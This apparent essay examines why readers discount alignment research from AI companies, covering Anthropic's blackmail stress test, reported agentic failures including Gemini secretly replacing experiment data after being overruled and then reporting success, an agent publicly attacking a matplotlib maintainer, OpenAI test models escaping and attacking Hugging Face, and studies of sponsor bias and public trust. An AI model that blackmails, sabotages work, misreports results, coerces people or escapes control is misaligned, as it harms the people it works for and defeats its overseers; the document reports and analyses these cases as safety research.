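Anthropic later came to a similar view of the cause. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, May 2026) explained that Claude 4's safety training had consisted almost entirely of chat conversations in which the model had no tools such as email. In unfamiliar situations, the model treated the prompt as "the beginning of a dramatic story" and acted as an AI would in the texts it had learned from, many of them probably science fiction. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a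 name other than Claude. Training a model on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and stories about well-behaved AIs lowered its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

Anthropic made a stronger claim on X. It said it believed the original source of the behavior was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. *Anthropic’s focus on hyperstition* (2026) objects that the research does not show this. (Hyperstition is the idea that writing about misaligned AI helps to bring it into existence.)

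The objection is sound, because good stories might suppress blackmail whatever its origin. The model could equally have learned the behavior from stories about people, such as an employee who is about to lose his job. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to train two models that differ only in whether their training data includes text about evil AI, and compare their behavior. Anthropic's explanation also suits the company, because it shifts attention from the company's choice to train on the text to the people who wrote it, some of whom were warning about AI.

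The blackmail would be a problem even if the model was just continuing a story. Evan Hubinger, replying to critics of the study, pointed out that predicting what comes next underlies everything a language model does, including its useful work. Real inboxes contain affairs, dismissals and office feuds, and a company does not want an assistant that turns to blackmail whenever its situation resembles a thriller. The objection that the model was following a familiar story works better against the idea that it has a lasting wish to survive. The experiment did not establish such a wish, and Richard Seymour also rejected the idea in Jacobin.

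### Repetition and salesmanship

The commenter who was tired of Anthropic's "song and dance" pointed readers to a smaller thread, where someone had asked, "How many more similar pieces is Anthropic going to put out?" That person described a formula in which researchers put a gun in the room, the robot fires it, and the company concludes that nobody else should have the technology. The last step doesn't fit this study, because Anthropic called for more testing by all developers and published its code so that others could repeat the experiment.

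The complaint points to a real problem, although repetition doesn't make a result false. If researchers try many scenarios and publish only the alarming ones, readers can't tell whether failures are rare or common. A model that misbehaved in one scenario out of 200 could produce the same headline as a model that misbehaved in 150. Researchers could largely solve this by reporting how many scenarios they tried.

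Commenters made the commercial objection in several ways. The commenter gurkenjunge97 wrote that publishing evidence that models are dangerous "conveniently implies they are very powerful" without the company having to prove it. Philpax replied that if the study was an advertisement for Anthropic's models, it was not a great one. Claude Opus 4 tied for the worst score, and a customer choosing by these results would have picked GPT-4o or Llama instead. A third commenter, fleebee, answered that the study made all such models look intelligent and capable of scheming. Claude's bad score doesn't refute that argument, but the test is a poor demonstration of intelligence because the model only had to connect a few emails.

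Somebody in the smaller thread suggested a simpler motive. After a month of headlines about Claude resorting to blackmail, they said, Anthropic wanted people to know that its competitors' models did the same. This is quite plausible, but it doesn't make the results less true. Anyone who could pay for access to the models could check the results with the published code.

By 2026 the finding had become more useful as publicity. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account for general readers, announced that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had scored perfectly on the blackmail test. Haiku 4.5's score means little because Anthropic had trained it on scenarios much like the test. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that such training can hide misalignment without doing much to reduce it elsewhere. Sonnet 4.5, which had the same kind of training, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved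 in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models. The later models' perfect scores are better evidence because Anthropic did not train them on these scenarios.

### What a stress test can show

A Hacker News commenter, jstummbillig, defended the blackmail study by saying, "In a stress test you want things to fail". Engineers who load a beam until it breaks don't conclude that beams usually break. Hubinger called the study an existence proof, which needs only one good example. Anthropic had trained its models not to do things like blackmail, and the study found at least one situation in which that training failed even though nobody had asked the models to do harm.

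It is not enough to show how often the same thing happens in use, which depends on two further quantities:

expected cases = number of tasks × share of tasks that resemble the scenario × rate of misbehavior in the scenario

The study measured only how often the model blackmailed someone once it was in the scenario. If one task in a million resembled that scenario and the model blackmailed someone in 96% of them, a billion tasks would lead to about 960 cases. If only one task in a trillion resembled it, there would probably be none. The reassuring results are limited too, because a model that blackmails no one in 100 control runs could still have a true rate as high as 3%, which would be intolerable in a product that people use millions of times a day.

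Hubinger accepted that the scenarios were unrealistic and described them as an early step in a search for the most realistic scenario in which a model still misbehaves. Researchers already have highly fictional scenarios that produce misbehavior and highly realistic ones that don't, and they are looking between the two. This is a reasonable defense as long as the search makes progress. If years of work produced misbehavior only in highly fictional scenarios, its absence from realistic ones would become evidence that the models were fairly safe.

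### The search continues

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four further failures in simulated workplaces: models secretly changed code, helped a user commit fraud, mislabeled data to influence later decisions, and coached people to disclose confidential information.

In the clearest case, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on a fictional research project and objected to an experiment on ethical grounds. After the project's leader overruled it, Gemini replaced some of the data so that the experiment would have no effect, then reported that the run had succeeded. It secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs and intervened openly, but without permission, in another eight. The other 11 models secretly intervened in one of their 220 runs combined.

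Unlike Alex at Summit Bridge, Gemini could have honestly refused to take part, which answers much of the objection that the scenario left the model no other way out. Still, in 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini wrote that it might be in a test, more often than any other model. The researchers were also looking for failures, and they warn against ranking models by the results. With only 20 runs, Gemini's true rate of secret sabotage in this scenario could be from about 34% to 74%.

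Lynch and colleagues also cite a case from real use. A volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts, rejected a contribution from an autonomous AI agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. This was an attempt to coerce a real person, though not blackmail. A single case is little evidence of how often agents do this, and how to interpret it depends partly on what the agent's owner had told it to do.

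### Whether Hugging Face changed anyone's mind

*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that in July 2026, models OpenAI was testing escaped its control and attacked Hugging Face, which observers called the first real-world loss of control of its kind. People had dismissed earlier findings because the company and employees in them were imaginary, but that objection did not apply to this incident.

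Many readers called it marketing anyway. On Tildes, a small discussion site, the top comment in *Unreleased OpenAI model escapes containment and hacks into Hugging Face* (2026), with 51 votes, said OpenAI had taken inspiration from "Anthropic's fearmongering marketing tactics". In *The first known runaway AI agent* (2026), Alderson had the impression that most commenters thought it was a stunt.

The evidence against a stunt is strong. Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16, five days before OpenAI admitted responsibility, and had gone to the police before it knew who was responsible. Later details embarrassed OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed several warning signs, and Jackson and Ford's *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (2026) reports that outside investigators dated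 the first to late May. To stage this, OpenAI would have needed the victim's help, a misleading police report, and outsiders willing to document its negligence.

Critics can more easily defend the weaker suspicion that OpenAI described a real failure in a way that flattered its models. In the Hacker News thread that mfiguiere (2026) started on the day of OpenAI's announcement, one commenter wrote, "Not saying this is marketing BS", but felt that the staff "may be exaggerating a bit here". Most early comments in the thread expressed alarm or discussed technical details.

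The journalist Casey Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, posted on Bluesky about the attack and got a hostile response. In Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* (2026), he sorts the replies into three groups. Some people called the attack "basically a marketing pitch", some said that software has no intentions, and others said the models had only learned from hacker stories and science fiction. Newton answers that a company under attack would hardly care where the attacker got the idea. He grants that OpenAI might benefit from appearing to have such capable models, but doubts that this outweighs the harm of seeming unable to control them.

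Commenters had made these same three arguments about the blackmail study a year earlier. The complaint about an artificial scenario is missing, as expected, because this attack was on a real company. However, Newton chose which replies to describe, and his critics on Bluesky may not have been the people who had complained about Summit Bridge. Researchers would have to follow the same people across discussions to find out whether anyone changed sides. Philpax argued against skeptics in both Hacker News threads.

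The incident seems to have changed the arguments of people with a public record more than their positions. Cal Newport and Leigh Phillips both accept that it happened. Newport blames the engineers who chose to build such agents, while Phillips sees a danger that labor should take seriously. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is consistent with both views, since it discusses misalignment that arose in training as well as gaps in the company's safeguards.

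Advocates of open models also treated the attack as real and used it to support their existing views. Hugging Face had needed an open model for its investigation and ended up using a Chinese one. Within a week of OpenAI's announcement, Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 organizations to share open security tools. Platformer regards the alliance mainly as a lobbying effort.

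## Why readers discount research paid for by AI companies

Some readers called the attack on Hugging Face marketing, even though Hugging Face had gone to the police before OpenAI admitted anything. They judged the news by the company behind it. Psychologists call a related habit discounting. In the early 1970s, Harold Kelley argued that people give one cause of an event less weight when they can see another plausible cause. An AI company might publish an alarming report because the danger is real or because it wants attention, and a reader who has the second explanation in mind will treat the report as weaker evidence of danger.

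### One report and two conclusions

Suppose two readers each see a 10% chance that some danger from AI is real. Both expect that if it is real, the company will publish an alarming report with probability 0.9. They disagree about what the company would do if there were no danger. The trusting reader thinks an alarming report would still appear with probability 0.1, and the distrustful reader puts that at 0.8. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief on new evidence, gives what each should think once the report is out:

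belief after the report = (0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × chance of a report without danger)

The trusting reader gets 0.09 ÷ 0.18, or 50%. The distrustful reader gets 0.09 ÷ 0.81, or about 11%. Both started with the same opinion of AI and reasoned correctly. Their conclusions are 39 points apart because they disagree about how far to trust the company.

Repeating the warning does little to bring the two readers closer together. A second report of the same kind would raise the trusting reader's confidence to 90%, but the distrustful reader would need 19 such reports to pass 50%. That count assumes each report is new evidence. If the company publishes warnings as a matter of policy, later reports add nothing to the first.

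Most people are less sure about a company than either of these two readers. Suppose a third reader also starts at 10% and thinks the trusting and distrustful readers are equally likely to be right about the company. After the report, this reader's belief in the danger rises to 18%, but their suspicion that the company raises alarms regardless rises from 50% to 82%, because such a company was much more likely to produce the report. Each new alarming finding can therefore reduce a company's credibility with people who think the danger unlikely, who are the people it most needs to convince. The forum user who was tired of Anthropic's "song and dance" may have been reasoning this way.

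All of this depends on the 0.8, which implies that an AI company would usually announce a danger that did not exist. That is a serious accusation. Other industries provide some evidence of how much funding biases research.

### What sponsors do to medical research

The effect of funding is best documented in medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, updated in 2017 by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, a network that compiles medical evidence, combined 75 papers comparing manufacturer-sponsored drug and device studies with studies that had other funders. The sponsored studies reported favorable results for the product 1.27 times as often and favorable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often. A 2003 review in JAMA by Justin Bekelman and colleagues found that the odds of a conclusion favoring industry were 3.6 times as high in sponsored research. Odds ratios look larger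 than ratios of frequencies when an outcome is common, so the two reviews' findings are closer than they look.

The sponsored studies in the Cochrane review did about as well as the rest on the usual quality checks, so the bias must mostly come from things those checks miss. A company can compare its drug with a weak rival, choose a flattering measure of success or leave a disappointing trial unpublished, and a reader of one well-designed trial can't detect any of this.

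A rough calculation shows how much these figures should matter. Suppose half of all tested drugs work, and independent trials come out favorable for 80% of the drugs that work and 20% of those that don't. A favorable independent trial then raises the chance that a drug works from 50% to 80%. Sponsored trials come out favorable 1.27 times as often, or 63.5% of the time instead of 50%. If all the extra favorable results came from drugs that don't work, a favorable sponsored trial would raise the chance only to 63%. The right discount for sponsored trials could be smaller, since companies may be good at picking drugs that work.

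A sponsored trial therefore loses much of its value as evidence, but not all of it. In this example, a favorable result is 1.7 times as likely for a drug that works as for one that doesn't. For the distrustful reader of the AI report, the ratio is only about 1.1 (0.9 to 0.8), which reflects more distrust than the average drug company deserves.

In 1998, Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 review articles on the health effects of passive smoking for JAMA. They found that 94% of reviews whose authors had ties to tobacco companies concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 13% of the other reviews. Readers who knew about these ties could usually predict a review's conclusion, so they learned little from reading it.

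### The Grey Hoodie Project

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) makes the fullest comparison between the technology and tobacco industries. Its name comes from Project Whitecoat, a tobacco industry scheme to recruit sympathetic scientists. In 1954 cigarette companies ran "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers, promising to cooperate with public health experts. They also set up a research council, which by 1986 boasted of having spent over $130 million on nearly 2,600 scientific papers. Lawyers often decided what the council funded, refusing proposals that acknowledged that smoking was dangerous and welcoming ones that blamed lung cancer on something else, such as keeping pet birds.

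Abdalla and Abdalla see the same pattern in technology companies, which began funding work on AI ethics when public opinion turned against them in the late 2010s. They looked up the published CVs of computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto to measure how widespread company funding was. The companies they counted include Google, Microsoft, Facebook and OpenAI.

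| Professors | Direct funding, where funding is known | Any financial tie, where ties are known |
|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| Working on AI | 48 of 83 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) |
| At least one paper on AI ethics | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

People usually quote the 97%, but it covers a student fellowship or an internship decades ago as well as a current grant. It also leaves out 16 ethics authors whose histories the researchers could not establish. If none of those 16 had a tie, the share would be 65%. The more informative column, on direct funding, shows that companies funded professors who write about ethics at the same rate as other professors who work on AI. That looks more like an industry paying for a great deal of computer science, ethics included, than a campaign aimed at ethicists.

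The project did not compare what funded and unfunded professors wrote, so it has no effect size, unlike the medical reviews. Abdalla and Abdalla say they cannot prove any intent to influence academics, and note that only lawsuits exposed the tobacco companies' intentions. They think money affects research without anyone intending it, because people who need grants drift toward questions that funders like. They also point out that Google has used the same argument, dismissing a watchdog group's criticism on the grounds that the group was funded by Oracle, which had an incentive to hurt Google.

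### A bias that usually hides harm

Sponsored research in medicine and tobacco made the sponsors' products look better than they were, but an alignment finding makes the sponsor's product look worse. If AI companies had the same bias in favor of their products, they would publish too few alarming findings, and readers should give extra weight to those they did publish.

All three readers in the table start with a 10% estimate that the danger is real. One of them thinks the AI company conceals bad news, so that an alarming report appears with probability 0.3 if the danger is real and 0.02 if it isn't. The report raises this reader's estimate more than the trusting reader's, even though this reader distrusts the company as much as anyone.

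| What the reader thinks of the company | Belief in the danger after an alarming report | Belief if no report appears |
|---|---|---|
| It reports honestly | 50% | 1% |
| It raises alarms regardless | 11% | 5% |
| It conceals bad news | 63% | 7% |

To interpret a finding, a distrustful reader therefore has to decide which way the company is likely to mislead. Either way, the last column shows that a company's silence should not reassure the reader much.

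AI companies do sometimes show the ordinary bias of funders toward favorable results. Abdalla and Abdalla cite leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in papers on certain subjects. Timnit Gebru's dispute with Google was over a paper the company objected to. In December 2025, Wired reported that OpenAI had become hesitant to publish research on the economic harm AI might do, and that an economist had left because of this. OpenAI said it had only widened the scope of its economic research team's work.

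Critics can answer that a warning about a model's great power advertises the company that built it, but the history of tobacco gives them a stronger argument. Cigarette companies spent much of their research money on sound studies of the basic biology of cancer. The results were often true and useful, but the funding served the industry because scientists were studying cells instead of cigarettes. Alignment research could serve AI companies in the same way if it kept attention on future models and away from issues over which people are already suing them.

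Later research gives this some support. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Ilan Strauss and colleagues analyzed 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five leading AI companies and six universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies' research had increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while their attention to problems that arise in use, such as bias, had declined. The study also found large gaps on subjects including medical uses, addictive features and copyright. Critics would expect this pattern, but it would also appear if companies studied what only they can study, since outsiders can examine a released model for bias but can't examine an unreleased one.

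Even if the critics are right, the bias is in what companies choose to study. That gives readers reason to distrust a company's priorities, but much less reason to doubt that a model blackmailed a fictional executive in 96 out of 100 runs.

### Safetywashing

Companies can also bias safety research toward reassurance. In the 2024 paper *Safetywashing*, Richard Ren and colleagues used the title word to mean presenting ordinary progress in AI as progress in safety. They combined each model's scores on standard tests of ability into a single number, did this for dozens of models, and found that scores on popular safety tests often followed that number closely. On TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the correlation was around 0.8. A company that only trained a larger model could therefore expect a better score and announce that its AI had become more truthful.

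Some tests did not fit the pattern. More capable models scored as more dangerous on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons. Ren and colleagues recommended that researchers report how strongly any new safety test correlates with general ability, so readers can tell whether the test measures anything else.

The models in that study are long obsolete, and its criticism applies poorly to most alignment findings. Claude Opus 4 was Anthropic's most capable model when it tied for the worst score on the blackmail test, so that result is hard to read as a capability gain relabeled as safety. A related doubt does apply to the perfect scores Anthropic announced later, because the first model to get one had been trained on scenarios much like the test. Critics who read alignment findings as hype tend to focus on the alarming ones, but a company's interest in the result is plainest when the findings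 are reassuring.

### How physicians judged a sponsor

In 2012 Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues published an experiment in the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM) on how expert readers treat research funding. NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) describes the design. The researchers wrote summaries of trials of three made-up drugs and sent them to internists, of whom 269 took part. The researchers randomly varied how rigorous each trial was, including its size, its dropout rate and whether patients knew which treatment they were getting. They also varied the funding statement, which named a drug company, the National Institutes of Health, the American government's medical research agency, or no funder.

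The physicians' odds of being willing to prescribe a drug were nearly five times higher after a high-rigor trial than after a low-rigor one, but the sponsor also mattered. BioCentury's *NEJM editor* (2012) reports that they were half as willing to prescribe after a company-funded trial as after an NIH-funded trial that used the same methods. The published odds ratio was 0.52, so if 50% of physicians would have prescribed a drug after the NIH trial, about 34% would have done so after the company's. Naming a company as the funder also lowered their confidence in the results and led them to rate the same methods as less rigorous. The effect of company funding was about as large for the most rigorous trials as for the least rigorous.

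People disagreed about whether the physicians were right. The result worried Kesselheim and colleagues, who argued that "methodologic rigor", rather than funding, should mainly determine a trial's credibility, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *Clinical Research* (2012). Jeffrey Drazen, the journal's editor, agreed with them in an editorial. The physicians had been good at telling good designs from bad ones, and the reviewer for NEJM Clinician was more sympathetic to them, suggesting that past events had taught them to be skeptical.

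The Cochrane figures support the physicians' principle of considering who funded a study. If a sponsor's influence works through choices that a summary doesn't reveal, two summaries that describe the same methods but have different funders are not equally good evidence. But the physicians were wrong to rate the methods as weaker, because the methods were identical. Readers make the same mistake if they decide that the experiments in an Anthropic paper are badly designed because Anthropic ran them.

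A serious weakness of the experiment is that participants knew the trials were invented and that the researchers were studying the effect of funding disclosures, so some may have shown more suspicion than they would have felt at work. The experiment also tested good news about a drug, which a sponsor wants readers to believe. The discount may not be the same for bad news about the sponsor's own product.

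### Speaking against one's own interest

Psychologists have also studied what happens when people argue against their own interests. In 1966 Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams showed people a statement about how much power prosecutors should have, and attributed it either to a prosecutor or to a convicted criminal. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued that prosecutors should have less power, but he was at least as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued that they should have more.

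In 1978, Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken described two suspicions that lead listeners to discount what a speaker says. Listeners may suspect that the speaker's background has given him a one-sided view of the facts, which the researchers called knowledge bias. Or they may suspect that he knows better and is saying what suits him or his audience, which they called reporting bias. In their experiments, a speaker who took an unexpected side persuaded more people, because neither suspicion could explain what he said and listeners concluded that the facts had convinced him.

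An AI company that reports its own model's misconduct doesn't gain the credibility that a criminal gains by arguing for stronger prosecutors, because that effect depends on what listeners think the speaker wants. Everybody knows that a criminal would prefer weak prosecutors, but people disagree about whether an AI company would prefer a public that fears its models. A reader who thinks that fear repels customers will take the report as a confession, while one persuaded by Michael Serazio will take it as a sales pitch. Like the two readers who began at 10%, they differ on how likely the company would be to publish an alarming report if there were no danger.

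The evidence on whether warnings benefit AI companies is too thin to support either extreme. Someone who found it evenly balanced might put that probability at 0.4, and an alarming report would then raise their belief from 10% to 20%. The probability should be lower for a finding that doesn't advertise the model, such as a report that the model lied about its own work.

Companies find it harder to answer suspicions of knowledge bias (that their researchers' beliefs are skewed) than of reporting bias (that their researchers misreport what they believe). An employee who gives up shares to speak, as Jacob Coxon did, is probably saying what he believes. But many of Anthropic's early staff already feared AI when they joined, so their sacrifices can't show that they weigh the evidence fairly. It would help more if someone outside that group ran the same experiment and got the same result.

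### Trust in the tool, the company and the scientist

Surveys suggest that the distrust is widespread. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 59% of American adults had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. Among the AI experts Pew surveyed, 55% said the same, so it is hard to attribute the public's distrust to ignorance. Americans have much more confidence in scientists, with 76% of adults in a Pew survey published in November 2024 expressing at least a fair amount of confidence that scientists act in the public's best interests.

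A researcher at an AI company is both a scientist and a company employee, and those figures don't show which of the two a reader has in mind. A more relevant result comes from a 2019 Pew survey, in which 58% of American adults said they trusted scientific findings less when an industry group had funded them. These self-reports are weaker evidence than an experiment, but they match what the physicians did. None of these surveys covered alignment findings, and all of them predate the incidents of summer 2026.

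A much larger body of evidence comes from Reddit, though it concerns a different kind of trust. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues, 2025) covers about 230,000 posts written in 39 Reddit forums between November 2022 and June 2025. Paid annotators first read a sample of 2,690 posts, with five people judging whether each post expressed trust in generative AI, distrust, both or neither. The researchers kept the 2,227 posts on which at least three of the five agreed. They tested a range of language models against these judgments, then used the best one, GPT-5.1, to label the full collection.

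GPT-5.1 labeled 31% of the posts as expressing trust, 26% as expressing distrust and 41% as neither. Pessianzadeh and colleagues conclude that trust modestly outweighs distrust, but the five-point lead is too small to rely on, because human readers found more distrust (44%) than trust (36%) in the study's own sample. The model was good at recognizing clear cases, but when it labeled a post "neither", it was right only 55% of the time.

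Most posts expressing trust or distrust were based on the writer's own experience with the tools. They often mentioned competence and reliability but seldom integrity. In one post that the study counts as distrust, the writer complains that GPT-4 had stopped following instructions. That writer may have no opinion about OpenAI's honesty. Likewise, someone who uses Claude all day may still dismiss everything Anthropic publishes about it. Posts cited companies more often as a reason for distrust than for trust, however, which fits the surveys.

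Software developers, academics and business leaders expressed more trust than distrust, while AI ethicists and the general public expressed more distrust. However, GPT-5.1 guessed each writer's group from the text of the post, and Reddit's users are younger and keener on technology than most people. The study supports the modest conclusion that good products don't by themselves make a company's research believable, since people judge products mainly by whether they work.

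### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI had earlier asked METR, a nonprofit evaluator, to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation, which had given outsiders a reason to believe OpenAI's account of the attack.

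OpenAI said the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company gave few details. It told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not connect the firings with METR. It told NPR, in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), that each had broken the rules more than once and that the violations, in NPR's paraphrase, "went beyond" work with an outside evaluator. That wording suggests that this work was part of the complaint.

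Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in posts on X and in a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Korbak said the company told him, without putting anything in writing, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said he was told that he spoke too much to outside safety organizations, and denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property. OpenAI told Wang that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, she had received access to the inbox for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and reported the matter within minutes when she opened a sensitive message by accident.

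According to a later report, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), OpenAI believed that the three had leaked model designs to an outside expert. The company reportedly checked their personal phones and found that they had set messages to disappear in chats with Ryan Greenblatt. He was then at Redwood Research, a safety organization that had worked with METR on the investigation. Many people use that setting for ordinary privacy, but it may leave both OpenAI and the researchers unable to prove what was and wasn't shared.

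Nobody disputes that Korbak and Balesni talked to outsiders a great deal or that Wang opened the email. The two sides disagree about whether these actions broke the rules. Korbak and colleagues write that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that OpenAI was developing its internal policies "in real time". If so, both sides could be sincere, because the researchers may have followed the old custom while the company enforced a stricter reading of the rules. Outsiders can't settle the dispute because OpenAI has published no specific charge.

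No poll measured trust in OpenAI before and after the firings, so their effect on outside opinion has to be judged from individual reactions. The most prominent was an October 29 letter to Sam Altman from twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, about the dismissal of "apparent whistleblowers". It asked him to promise not to fire staff who share safety information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). Citing the New York Times, the letter added that two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing needed to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. OpenAI's answer to an earlier letter from Casar had not mentioned those warnings.

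These legislators trust OpenAI less than they did, and they suspect it of hiding how bad things are, not of hype. If the researchers are right, the same suspicion should extend to OpenAI's publications, because staff who fear for their jobs will hold back unwelcome results. Korbak et al. say that former colleagues have already become afraid to speak. A reader who believes this should be more worried by the alarming findings OpenAI publishes and less reassured by the favorable ones.

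The firings are hard to explain if alignment findings are hype, because a company that profited from alarm would have little reason to fire people for spreading it, unless it wanted to control which alarms the public heard. OpenAI said it agreed with the three researchers' recommendations and was still committed to bringing in outside evaluators. Casar asked in the letter whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. A full answer would help outsiders judge how much its published research leaves out.

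## What wording, contact and messenger do to belief

When readers discount an AI company's research, the company can explain the research better or try to earn more trust. A better explanation helps only people who lack information. A clearer summary won't change the mind of someone who has read the blackmail study closely and still thinks Anthropic designed it for publicity.

### Whether skeptics lack information or trust

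Social scientists call the assumption that people doubt experts because they know too little the "knowledge deficit model". Its best support in this debate comes from a survey of AI specialists. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a large machine learning conference, and received 111 replies. The answers formed two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool that would have no goals of its own and could always be switched off, while others saw it as a potentially uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. The clusters overlapped. Of all respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought such risks generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have held both opinions.

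Respondents who saw AI as a tool tended to know less about the theory behind the warnings. One part of that theory is instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would share some sub-goals, such as staying switched on, because these help with almost any goal. The share who knew this idea well or fairly well was 21%, which Field's abstract describes as the share who had heard of it. Another 16% or so knew a little about it, and 63% had at most heard the name.

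Field suggests that some skepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it, but the correlations are too weak to establish this. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. People who are already worried may also read more about the danger, and safety researchers learn these terms at work. Among the 26 respondents familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), about four, or 15%, thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. If ten of the 26 were safety researchers who all rejected that claim, the rate among the other 16 would be 25%, and the safety researchers' occupation would explain much of the gap.

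Field also ran a small experiment, which better tests whether information changes minds. Participants read one of four randomly assigned texts: a summary of the alignment problem by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, a dramatic near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a Wired article that did not mention extinction. Opinions barely moved, and the texts did not differ significantly in their effect. Only 87 people reached that part of the survey, about 22 per text, so the experiment could have detected only a large difference. Learning more theory would not have answered one participant's complaint that a text contained "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

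Other kinds of knowledge are associated with less worry. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2025), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues asked 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public about 71 things AI might do. The experts saw lower risks and greater benefits than the public did. But the paper also cites a 2024 study in which people who knew more about ChatGPT considered AI riskier.

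People who know more about AI can also be more distrustful. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a poll of 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, sorted respondents by their scores on a quiz about what AI could already do. Among high scorers, 79% considered possible extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers. About a quarter of high scorers trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety, a larger share than among all respondents. But the quiz's correct answers included that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, so the scores partly measured whether respondents already accepted alignment findings.

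More trust in AI companies might not lead to the response that people who issue warnings want. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) found that people who trusted companies to develop AI safely were less likely to support regulating it, while those who trusted the government to regulate AI were more likely to. These are correlations too, but they suggest that by persuading people its research is honest, a company could also persuade them that they can leave the problem to the company.

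### An evening at Harvard

In-person discussion changed some people's views at a Harvard event on March 11, 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presented the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then discussed objections for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, before taking questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed surveys before and after the event, out of roughly 180 who came.

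The survey asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. This makes the change look larger than it was, because 61% of respondents chose the same range both times and the average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. People who knew little about the subject moved most:

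| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(One other person had heard nothing about the subject before.)

This could have happened because newcomers lacked information and the event supplied it, or because they hold looser opinions and follow whichever speaker they heard last. To separate these explanations, the organizers would have needed a second audience that heard an equally able skeptic. Attendees may also have felt some pressure to agree, though the survey was anonymous. Soares was helping to measure the effect of his own talk. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and nobody knows whether they were less impressed.

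The results are very weak evidence of how hostile audiences react. Before the event, 93% of the 89 agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Only about six people did not agree, too few to show how doubters react, and even they had chosen to spend an evening hearing the case. A critic who considers the book free advertising for AI companies would probably have stayed at home. Such critics often know the argument well already, so even those willing to listen would belong in the lower rows of the table, where estimates moved little or fell. To learn how critics respond, an organizer would have to recruit them, pay them for their time and randomly assign half of them to hear something else.

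### Two research fields that seldom meet

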